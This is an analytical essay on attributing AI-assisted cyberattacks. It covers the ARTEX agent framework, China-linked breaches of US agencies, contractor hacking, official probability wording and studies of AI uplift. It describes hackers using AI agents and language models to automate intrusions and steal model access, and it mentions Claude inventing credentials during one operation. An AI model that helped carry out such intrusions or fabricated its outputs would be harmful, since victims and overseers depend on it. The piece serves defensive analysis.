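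Dozens of news outlets carried the story within a day, but nearly all were repeating the *Times*, whose sources were anonymous. Reuters could not verify the report. The IANS wire story *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) noted that none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. Pavithran pointed out in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that the FBI's November alert on ARTEX did not connect the tool to these breaches, and that Microsoft's findings about a Chinese group that used it do not establish that the same group attacked the agencies.

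China denies involvement. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, accused unnamed people of spreading disinformation for political purposes and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. The denial is weak evidence either way, since China would deny the accusation whether or not it was true. But China can point to a recent US mistake. In August the Justice Department announced that hackers had used a Chinese contractor's tools to breach the Senate and the Federal Reserve, then corrected itself to say that hackers had targeted both institutions but had not got in.

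#### What nobody has established

The public does not know what the intruders took, how far they got, whether they went beyond opportunistic probing, or whether one group carried out all three intrusions. The officials described the hackers only as affiliated with China, which could mean the Ministry of State Security, the army, a contractor or someone working alone. Officials and researchers told the *Times* that it was unusual for Chinese hackers to succeed at so many break-ins at once. Either an automated tool or several unrelated attackers would explain that.

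An attack on the FBI does not by itself imply a foreign government. *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a breach of FBI systems in September, only two months earlier, that investigators linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. A Chinese link is plausible for all three intrusions and fairly well supported for the system used by the CIA, but for the Agriculture Department there is little public evidence besides ARTEX.

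### What a free Chinese tool proves about its user

Where a tool was made is weak evidence of who is using it. Russian and Chinese hackers and many criminal gangs have for years used Cobalt Strike, a commercial American security-testing product. In 2017 North Korea and Russia each spread destructive malware with an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of.

The use of ARTEX is slightly more informative, because its first users were probably people who read Chinese and follow Chinese developers. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, who studies Chinese hacking, told the *Times* that China's security services are "often some of the first" to adopt a better tool. That argument would have been stronger in August than in November, when the framework had an English translation and thousands of copies. *Agentic Attacks*, a study for the cloud security firm Wiz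 (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents in the three weeks before 23 November. As such attacks become more common, the use of an AI agent is weaker evidence of who is responsible.

Microsoft's list of ARTEX users includes both Chinese and North Korean state groups. YAC News says the users also include two criminal gangs. If it means the two clusters that Microsoft has given only temporary names, it disagrees with McCarthy and Ramati, who describe one of them, Storm-0940, as aligned with the Chinese state. Analysts can disagree about whether a group serves a government even when they agree about which tool it used.

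*ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported 8,427 exposed control panels. Suppose that Chinese state hackers run 200 of them. A panel picked at random would have about a 2% chance of being theirs. If a state-run panel is fifty times as likely as any other to attack a system that the CIA uses, the chance that state hackers were behind such an attack rises to about 55%. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show that the choice of victim is much stronger evidence of state involvement than the tool is.

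Investigators can learn more from a particular installation than from the framework itself. The operator chooses a language model and a way to pay for it, writes instructions and decides which results to follow up. CrowdStrike had transcripts from the server that Vapor Panda left exposed, and McCarthy and Ramati had one operator's leaked logs, which let them see an attack from both sides. Similar records from the November breaches, if American investigators have any, would be much better evidence than the name of the tool.

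### Contractors and hackers who steal for themselves

A hacking group can have more than one employer or purpose, though many attributions assume it has only one of each. The best-known example is the Chinese group APT41. In 2020 US prosecutors charged men connected with a company in Chengdu. The group carried out espionage and also broke into video game companies and sold the games' virtual currency, using the same people and some of the same tools for both. Similarly, Iranian state-linked hackers helped ransomware gangs for a share of the ransom, probably without their government's approval.

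Contractors make it even harder to tell whether an operation serves a state. American prosecutors who charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon in 2025 alleged that it sometimes hacked on the orders of the police or the Ministry of State Security, for about $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox. At other times, they said, it chose the victims itself and then tried to sell the stolen data to the same agencies. An intrusion of the second kind has no state sponsor when it happens but may gain one later if an agency buys the data, so evidence on the victim's network cannot settle whether it served a state.

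Contractors may also work for several agencies at once. According to YAC News, the Justice Department said the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company had run hacking platforms for both the Ministry of State Security and the army since at least 2018. If two agencies share a platform, analysts who recognise it can identify the supplier but not which agency was using it.

Governments have responded by using looser wording. In October 2026, agencies from seven countries published the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which describes hackers "enabled by" a company called Integrity Technology Group. The hackers combined automated scanning and large networks of hijacked devices with manual break-ins, and stole emails and passwords. "Enabled by" leaves open whether the company's staff did the hacking, rented out the equipment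 or both.

AI will probably make moonlighting easier. An employee who once needed colleagues to run a private theft at night can leave it to AI agents, perhaps on the employer's own servers and AI accounts. The theft would then have the same technical marks as the official work. So it makes sense to judge each operation separately, by who chose the target and who received the results, even if the same people carried out several.

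### Acting before the evidence is in

Attackers using ARTEX have gained administrator-level control in under three hours, but attribution still takes weeks or months. The United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the hacking campaign that led it to expel Russian diplomats in 2021, four months after the campaign came to light. AI can speed up the sorting of evidence, but it can't make informants or foreign courts act faster.

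Governments need different degrees of certainty for different responses. The US Treasury can impose sanctions when it has reason to believe that a person or company took part in or supported serious hacking. Prosecutors need a named individual and evidence that would persuade a jury, even if the accused will never appear before one. They may have to give up a secret source to get that evidence. Indictments therefore tend to come years after the operation.

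Attribution must meet the highest standard when a government wants to retaliate against a state. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, hacking by private people generally counts as a state's own act only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Tolerating hackers is not enough, though a state may have broken a separate duty by letting them operate from its territory. These rules are hard to apply to a company that picks its own victims and sells the results afterwards. A government that retaliates against the wrong state does so at its own risk, because its response is then unlawful.

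Officials have come close to blaming a state for the work of independent hackers. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into American military networks, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. An AI agent would have let the three reach many more networks in that time.

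A more recent case shows that early claims of responsibility can be misleading. In October and November 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration controls at hundreds of supermarkets in France and elsewhere in Europe, spoiling food. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* reports that two hacktivist groups generally considered pro-Russian, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed the attacks, while the French government formally blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. If France is right, a government that retaliated based on the groups' claims would have targeted the wrong country.

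Agencies can close the flaw, change the passwords, seize the servers and warn other likely victims within hours, without knowing who is responsible. Faisal reports that the FBI has also started a 90-day initiative against AI-driven attacks in general. These measures remove the intruder but do little to discourage the next one. A state has little reason to stop if it expects its rivals to need months to name it, and then to name only "China-affiliated" hackers.

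Sanctions on contractors avoid part of the problem, since the Treasury doesn't have to show which agency ordered each theft. They haven't yet proved much of a deterrent. The Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group in January 2025 over its links to the Chinese group Flax Typhoon. Twenty-one months later, the seven countries' advisory still described hackers as relying on the company.

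## How companies and governments word what they know

In December 2026, officials told the *New York Times* that they were "quite confident" of a Chinese link to the breach of the CIA's system. That phrase is not on any official scale. In written assessments, American and British analysts choose from a short list of words with agreed meanings. Companies have adopted some of these words without the rules for using them, so the same term can mean different things in two reports about the same hackers.

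### Probability and confidence

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. To prevent such misunderstandings, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US analysts, now gives each probability word a percentage range. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick", which the NCSC prints in its formal assessments.

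| US wording | US range | UK wording | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

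"Unlikely" probably misleads the most readers. In everyday speech it is close to "no", but if a British analyst uses it correctly, the events it describes should happen about three times in ten, and perhaps more often if the analyst is American.

A confidence level rates the evidence behind a judgement. High confidence usually means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means credible but thin or poorly corroborated information, and low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful information. Confidence is separate from probability. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence that an attack is very likely if the only source is one informant. Directive 203 forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

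No such rule binds companies, though some are careful. Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, studied a hacker who typed almost entirely in colloquial Turkish. It found strong support for the hacker being a Turkish speaker but had lower confidence that the hacker lives in Türkiye. Many threat reports merge those two claims.

### Observed, assessed and expected

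Threat reports mix observations, assessments and expectations, often in one paragraph, and the verbs ("saw", "assess", "will") may be the only way to tell them apart. An observation is something the reporting company or government has a record of, such as a log entry, a payment or a stolen file. An assessment is a conclusion drawn from observations, for example that one group carried out two break-ins. An expectation is a claim about what will happen.

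According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but "highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they operate".

Both halves of the sentence are forecasts. If the NCSC is using its own yardstick, it puts the chance of faster and larger operations at 80 to 90%, and the chance that AI will fundamentally change hackers' goals at 25 to 35%. The second is a substantial chance, but most readers would take the sentence to mean that the goals will stay the same. The NCSC gives no confidence level, so readers can't tell how good the evidence is. It also sets no date, and "fundamentally" is too vague for anyone to check later. For example, it is unclear whether a Russian intelligence service that began stealing cryptocurrency to fund itself would count.

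The second half is also odd because part of it has already happened. Microsoft had watched six groups use ARTEX to speed up their existing work. In May 2025 the NCSC had forecast that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that phrase is one step higher on the yardstick. The wording weakened over the next eighteen months even though the evidence grew stronger. The 2026 claim may be broader, covering whole operations rather than parts of them, or whoever wrote the web page may have applied the yardstick less strictly than is usual in a formal assessment.

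The launch of the same review included all three kinds of statement. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, previewed the speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. Horne observed that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the project behind the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He concluded that AI was helping people find flaws faster, and he forecast a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, a phrase that isn't on the yardstick. Martin added that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

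That gap could close quickly. Google's count of flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them jumped in August 2026, though that is only one month of data. But there would also be a large number of fixes if defenders were getting most of the benefit from AI.

Headlines often weaken or drop probability words. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would hit critical infrastructure in Britain by 2028. The headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) weakened this to "likely". In the agency's own press release, *Cyber chief*, Britain is "facing" such attacks within two years, with no mention of the 10 to 20% chance that they don't come.

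### What each reporter can see

AI companies can read what a hacker asked for, in which language and at what hour, and can sometimes watch an agent work through a victim's network. They usually can't follow the operation after the hacker copies the result elsewhere. They also can't see anyone who runs an open model on their own computer, as many users of ARTEX may do.

Security firms know what intruders touched and how long it took, because their software runs on the attacked computers and organisations call them in after a break-in. They seldom know whether AI helped. Cisco Talos has written that analysts can't determine most of the benefits attackers get from generative AI by looking at finished malware. For example, a program that a model wrote in a minute may look the same as one that a person wrote in a week.

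This limit affects a CrowdStrike (2025) press release about North Korean groups that had infiltrated more than 320 companies "using GenAI accelerated attacks". Most of these companies had hired remote workers who used false identities. A security firm can count such companies fairly well, but the headline links AI to all of them, and it would be hard to establish what AI did in each case.

Security firms can sometimes see the requests too, when hackers make mistakes. Programs such as Claude Code keep a log of conversations on the user's computer, and Talos has collected many logs that attackers left behind. CrowdStrike similarly got the transcripts of Vapor Panda's agents from an exposed server.

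Google has an unusually wide view because it both investigates break-ins and runs an AI model. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group said its evidence came from Mandiant's work for victims of break-ins, activity on Gemini and the group's own research. Amazon has a different view because hackers both attack its cloud customers and rent its machines.

Governments can draw on all of this, plus intercepted messages, informants and court orders. In its cyber strategy, the FBI writes that companies see hackers' activity first-hand, and that attribution is strongest when the FBI combines its own evidence with material from intelligence agencies, allies, companies and victims. The public sees little of this evidence. An August 2026 FBI advisory on hackers who target defence firms, communications, government and universities describes the sources of its evidence only as incident response and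 "investigative techniques".

### What each reporter gains

CrowdStrike released its count of 320 companies to coincide with Black Hat, a large security conference, and the release includes its stock market symbol. On 16 November 2026, the day its analysts described exploit_agent, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which warned of an era of autonomous attacks and promoted a Gemini-based product to defend against them. Security companies can sincerely believe that the threat is growing while also profiting from customers' belief that it is.

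Anthropic's incentives are more mixed. A report that hackers chose Claude is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable Claude is and how closely Anthropic watches its users. The company has argued for rules on powerful AI, and frightening cases support that argument.

Governments want money and cooperation, and sometimes a particular conclusion about a rival. The NCSC combined its warning about infrastructure with a call for urgent investment. In its alerts, the FBI uses the administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", for agents that are ordinary language models with tools. A government that has just suffered a breach may also prefer to blame a powerful foreign state, since that is less humiliating than being hacked by a teenager.

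These interests don't make a claim false, but they do make claims that could hurt the reporter easier to believe. Anthropic, for example, had no commercial reason to disclose that Claude invented credentials during the GTG-1002 operation. Talos found a hacker's mining software and an AI assistant on the same server and could have suggested that AI built the malware. Instead, it reported that the recovered conversations did not connect the assistant to the software.

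### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, one source reaches the reader by several routes and looks like several sources. If three independent analysts each had a 20% chance of being wrong about a claim, the chance that all three were wrong would be under 1%. If two of them had copied the third, that chance would be 20%.

The FBI's ARTEX alert of 13 November is a good example, and the FBI was open about its borrowing, with endnotes for most of the specific facts in the summary. One endnote covers both the claim that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours and the account of the ConnectWise compromise, so two of the alert's most striking facts come from a single source, which YAC News identified as Microsoft. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, traced the figure of 1,600 exposed control panels to the scanning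 company Censys.

A reader may then see the three-hour figure in Microsoft's research, the FBI's alert and a dozen newspapers, but they all report the same observation. The FBI's repetition adds some support, since its analysts presumably found the figure credible and may have seen similar cases, but the alert doesn't mention any check of their own. Repeating a claim can also accidentally strengthen its wording, and the two versions of the ConnectWise passage show how easily a detail can change.

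Some other evidence on ARTEX is first-hand. Greig reports that on the day of the alert, Amazon published its own study of several groups with links to China. They used the framework to steal access to AI models on a large scale, and used the stolen accounts to run the computing that found more accounts to steal. Another campaign used live deepfakes to try to pass cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. The FBI updated its warning on 5 December, and its advice for recognising ARTEX drew on reports it had received and its own investigations. It also published network addresses but cautioned that these were historical observations and that some might since have been reassigned to innocent users.

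In its 2025 threat report, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of the social engineering observed worldwide. The word "reportedly" indicates that the figure came from another source, but news stories that attribute the figure to ENISA tend to leave it out.

### Google's changing words

Google has published regular reports on hackers' use of AI since January 2025, so readers can follow how its wording has changed. In the first, Google found that hackers were more productive with Gemini but had not yet developed new capabilities. The table gives the wording of the later reports, including an October 2026 guide to ARTEX, and the main new event disclosed in each.

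| Report | Wording | New event |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | "a new operational phase of AI abuse" | Malware that consults a language model while it runs |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | "productivity gains" in research, deception and malware development | More groups doing similar things |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | "industrial-scale application of generative models" | Agent tools used against a Japanese technology company |
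| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026 | "From Prompting to Autonomy" | A mass theft of credentials planned, built and run in under six hours |
| Google, October 2026 | "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" | ARTEX and similar frameworks in real break-ins |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026 | "Crosses a Significant Threshold" | exploit_agent |

Nearly every report announces a transition, and they can't all be equally important. The November 2025 report said hackers were "no longer" using AI just for productivity gains, yet three months later the February report's introduction described productivity gains again. This was a change of emphasis rather than a retreat by hackers. The November report led with a few unusual pieces of malware, and the February report led with what most groups were doing.

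Google worded its November finding in three ways. The full report described hackers as "deploying" new AI-enabled malware in active operations. A shorter post published the same day, Google (2025), described them as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Sandra Joyce, who heads the threat intelligence group, combined the two in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, which described hackers as "experimenting with deploying" the malware. The report covered five malware families, of which Google had seen three in real operations and classed two as experimental, so each verb was true of some of them. The most important of the three was a program that Russia's APT28 used in Ukraine, which used a language model to write the commands it then ran.

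The evidence behind the reports changed as well. In January 2025 Google studied what hackers typed into Gemini, and people mostly use chatbots to ask questions and get help. By May 2026 it was also drawing on Mandiant's investigations inside victims' networks, where analysts are much more likely to find AI agents in use. Some of the apparent shift from using AI for advice to using it to act therefore comes from the change in evidence.

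Publication dates don't reliably show when events happened. The six-hour theft appears in the September report, but CyberInsider places the intrusion in the second quarter of 2026, around the time of the May report or soon after. Going by the date of the intrusion puts the automation several months earlier.

Quotations from the September report use the strongest language so far. In Gizmodo's account, hackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", and SecurityBrief quotes Google calling one operation "a critical evolution in threat actor methodology". John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, went furthest in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, adding that their operations have benefited. The assumption is reasonable, given how many office workers use AI, but Google can't have observed that every threat actor uses it, and no finding could easily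 contradict the claim.

Apart from the wording, two things changed. By late 2025 some malware was consulting language models in real attacks, and during 2026 agents began to carry out large parts of real intrusions. The second change is much better supported, because Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Trend Micro each found cases. The exploit_agent case is important, but it is only one case. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes it as a single framework that exploits flaws for which software makers have already issued fixes. Calling it a "threshold" is accurate if the word means the first known example, but calling it an "era" would require many more examples.

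### What governments attribute to each state

Official statements often list aims and states together without matching each aim to a state. Gabbard's statement to Congress attributed one set of aims to the four states and the ransomware gangs. The FBI's cyber strategy attributes spying, theft of proprietary data and pre-positioning to state-sponsored hackers in general. In its overview of the threat, the strategy lists cryptocurrency theft under the criminal marketplace, although the FBI blames North Korea for the two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record.

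More specific documents allow a rough match with the three purposes. The table covers the purposes they attribute most clearly.

| State | Sanctions evasion | Intelligence collection | Persistent access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | ODNI's 2026 assessment; 13-country advisory on telecom break-ins, 2025 | ODNI's 2026 assessment; US advisory on Volt Typhoon, 2024 |
| Russia | – | ODNI's 2026 assessment | ODNI's 2026 assessment, as a threat of attacks |
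| North Korea | ODNI's 2026 assessment; alert on IT workers, 2026 | ODNI's 2026 assessment | – |
| Iran | US advisory on ransomware, 2024, as the hackers' own income | The same advisory, on behalf of the state | The same advisory, as access passed to ransomware gangs |

These judgements depend on targets and behaviour, and AI plays little part in them. An empty cell does not mean that a state never engages in that activity. North Korean groups, for instance, keep access to networks for months, but officials treat that as a step towards theft. The Volt Typhoon advisory is the only one of these in which the agencies express "high confidence" about the purpose itself.

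Government statements about AI mostly describe what it can do and give less attention to the states using it. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence. Martin quotes its timetable: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC extended its forecast to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, arguing that steady progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation. Laboratory tests can measure a step change in what models can do, but they provide much less evidence of what Chinese or Iranian hackers did with the models that month.

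In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Google's account of exploit_agent, published six weeks before that deadline, appears to contradict the forecast, though this depends on what counts as "advanced". exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have a fix, and its known victims were mostly websites. Even a clear miss would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, because "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance, and events with those odds happen often. Judging a forecaster's record takes dozens of forecasts, and few agencies publish a score.

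### Measuring uplift

Researchers can measure how much AI helps in a laboratory by giving it to a random half of the participants and comparing results. Nobody can run that experiment on a foreign intelligence service, so what a group would have achieved without AI is always a guess, and studies of real attackers rely on indirect measures.

#### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the hacking methods in the summaries to MITRE's catalogue. This gave 13,873 actions, which covered all fourteen of MITRE's goals and 482 techniques.

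They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a user who had built working malware would score highly even if no victim had been identified yet. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift alone, since it includes the user's own threat level.

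Most users wanted help with preparation. About 67% developed malware, and 84% used methods for avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. They scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, but the scoring appears to give such methods extra weight, which would explain part of the gap.

The headline result is a rise in the share of accounts with medium risk or higher, from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Other measures changed much less. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, the use of Claude to map a victim's accounts rose by 8.9%, and requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%. If many accounts were close to the medium-risk threshold, a modest shift in behaviour could have moved them across it, so the rise in the share may exaggerate how much behaviour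 changed.

Anthropic can also count only the people it catches. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier users relative to the others, their share would have risen from 33% to 56% with no change in what hackers were doing. Better detection seems unlikely to explain the whole rise over six months, but a smaller improvement could explain a good part of it. The company has since tuned its detection towards the highest-risk users, which will make the next comparison harder to interpret.

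The study may also miss the most capable attackers, who can use open models or split their work among several providers. It counts accounts rather than groups, and one group may hold many. Except for GTG-1002, it reports the accounts together, so it can't show whether state-aligned groups differ from criminals. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, but Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how it used agents to link its techniques. The sample ends four months before ARTEX made that kind of linking available to anyone.

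#### Talos's abandoned logs

Talos read the logs, instruction files and tools that hackers had left behind on their own computers, and found three main uses of AI: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale and looking for flaws. Its evidence consists of case studies rather than the kind of totals that Anthropic published.

The results of these cases varied widely. A beginner who barely understood the code built a tool for knocking websites offline and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a flaw into a system for stealing passwords. It drew on a list of 90 million web addresses, narrowed to 9,180 targets. The files Talos recovered held material from 54 of those targets. A tester who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on one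 website, and none worked. By contrast, a toolkit called Hephaestus broke into organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, without anyone directing the steps.

Talos concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Beginners got tools that worked badly and that they couldn't improve, while experts built things that surprised the researchers. Data from Guru and colleagues seems to contradict this. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of its variation.

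Anthropic's score rises when a user asks for dangerous help, and a beginner can ask for the same help as an expert. Talos instead looked at whether the result worked. A beginner who tells an agent to spread through a network could therefore score highly with Anthropic and still fail to do it. That would also explain how the FBI can warn that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks even though so many of those attacks fail.

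Talos's sample has its own bias, since it contains only hackers careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them. They are probably less skilled than average, and few are likely to work for an intelligence service. Their skill is also hard to judge, because a log in which the model does most of the work shows little about what the hacker could have done alone.

A better measure would have outsiders count one group's results before and after it adopted AI. Spies don't publish their results, but cryptocurrency thefts appear on a public ledger, so North Korea's thefts come closest to allowing this comparison. Even there, a single very large theft can hide any effect of AI.
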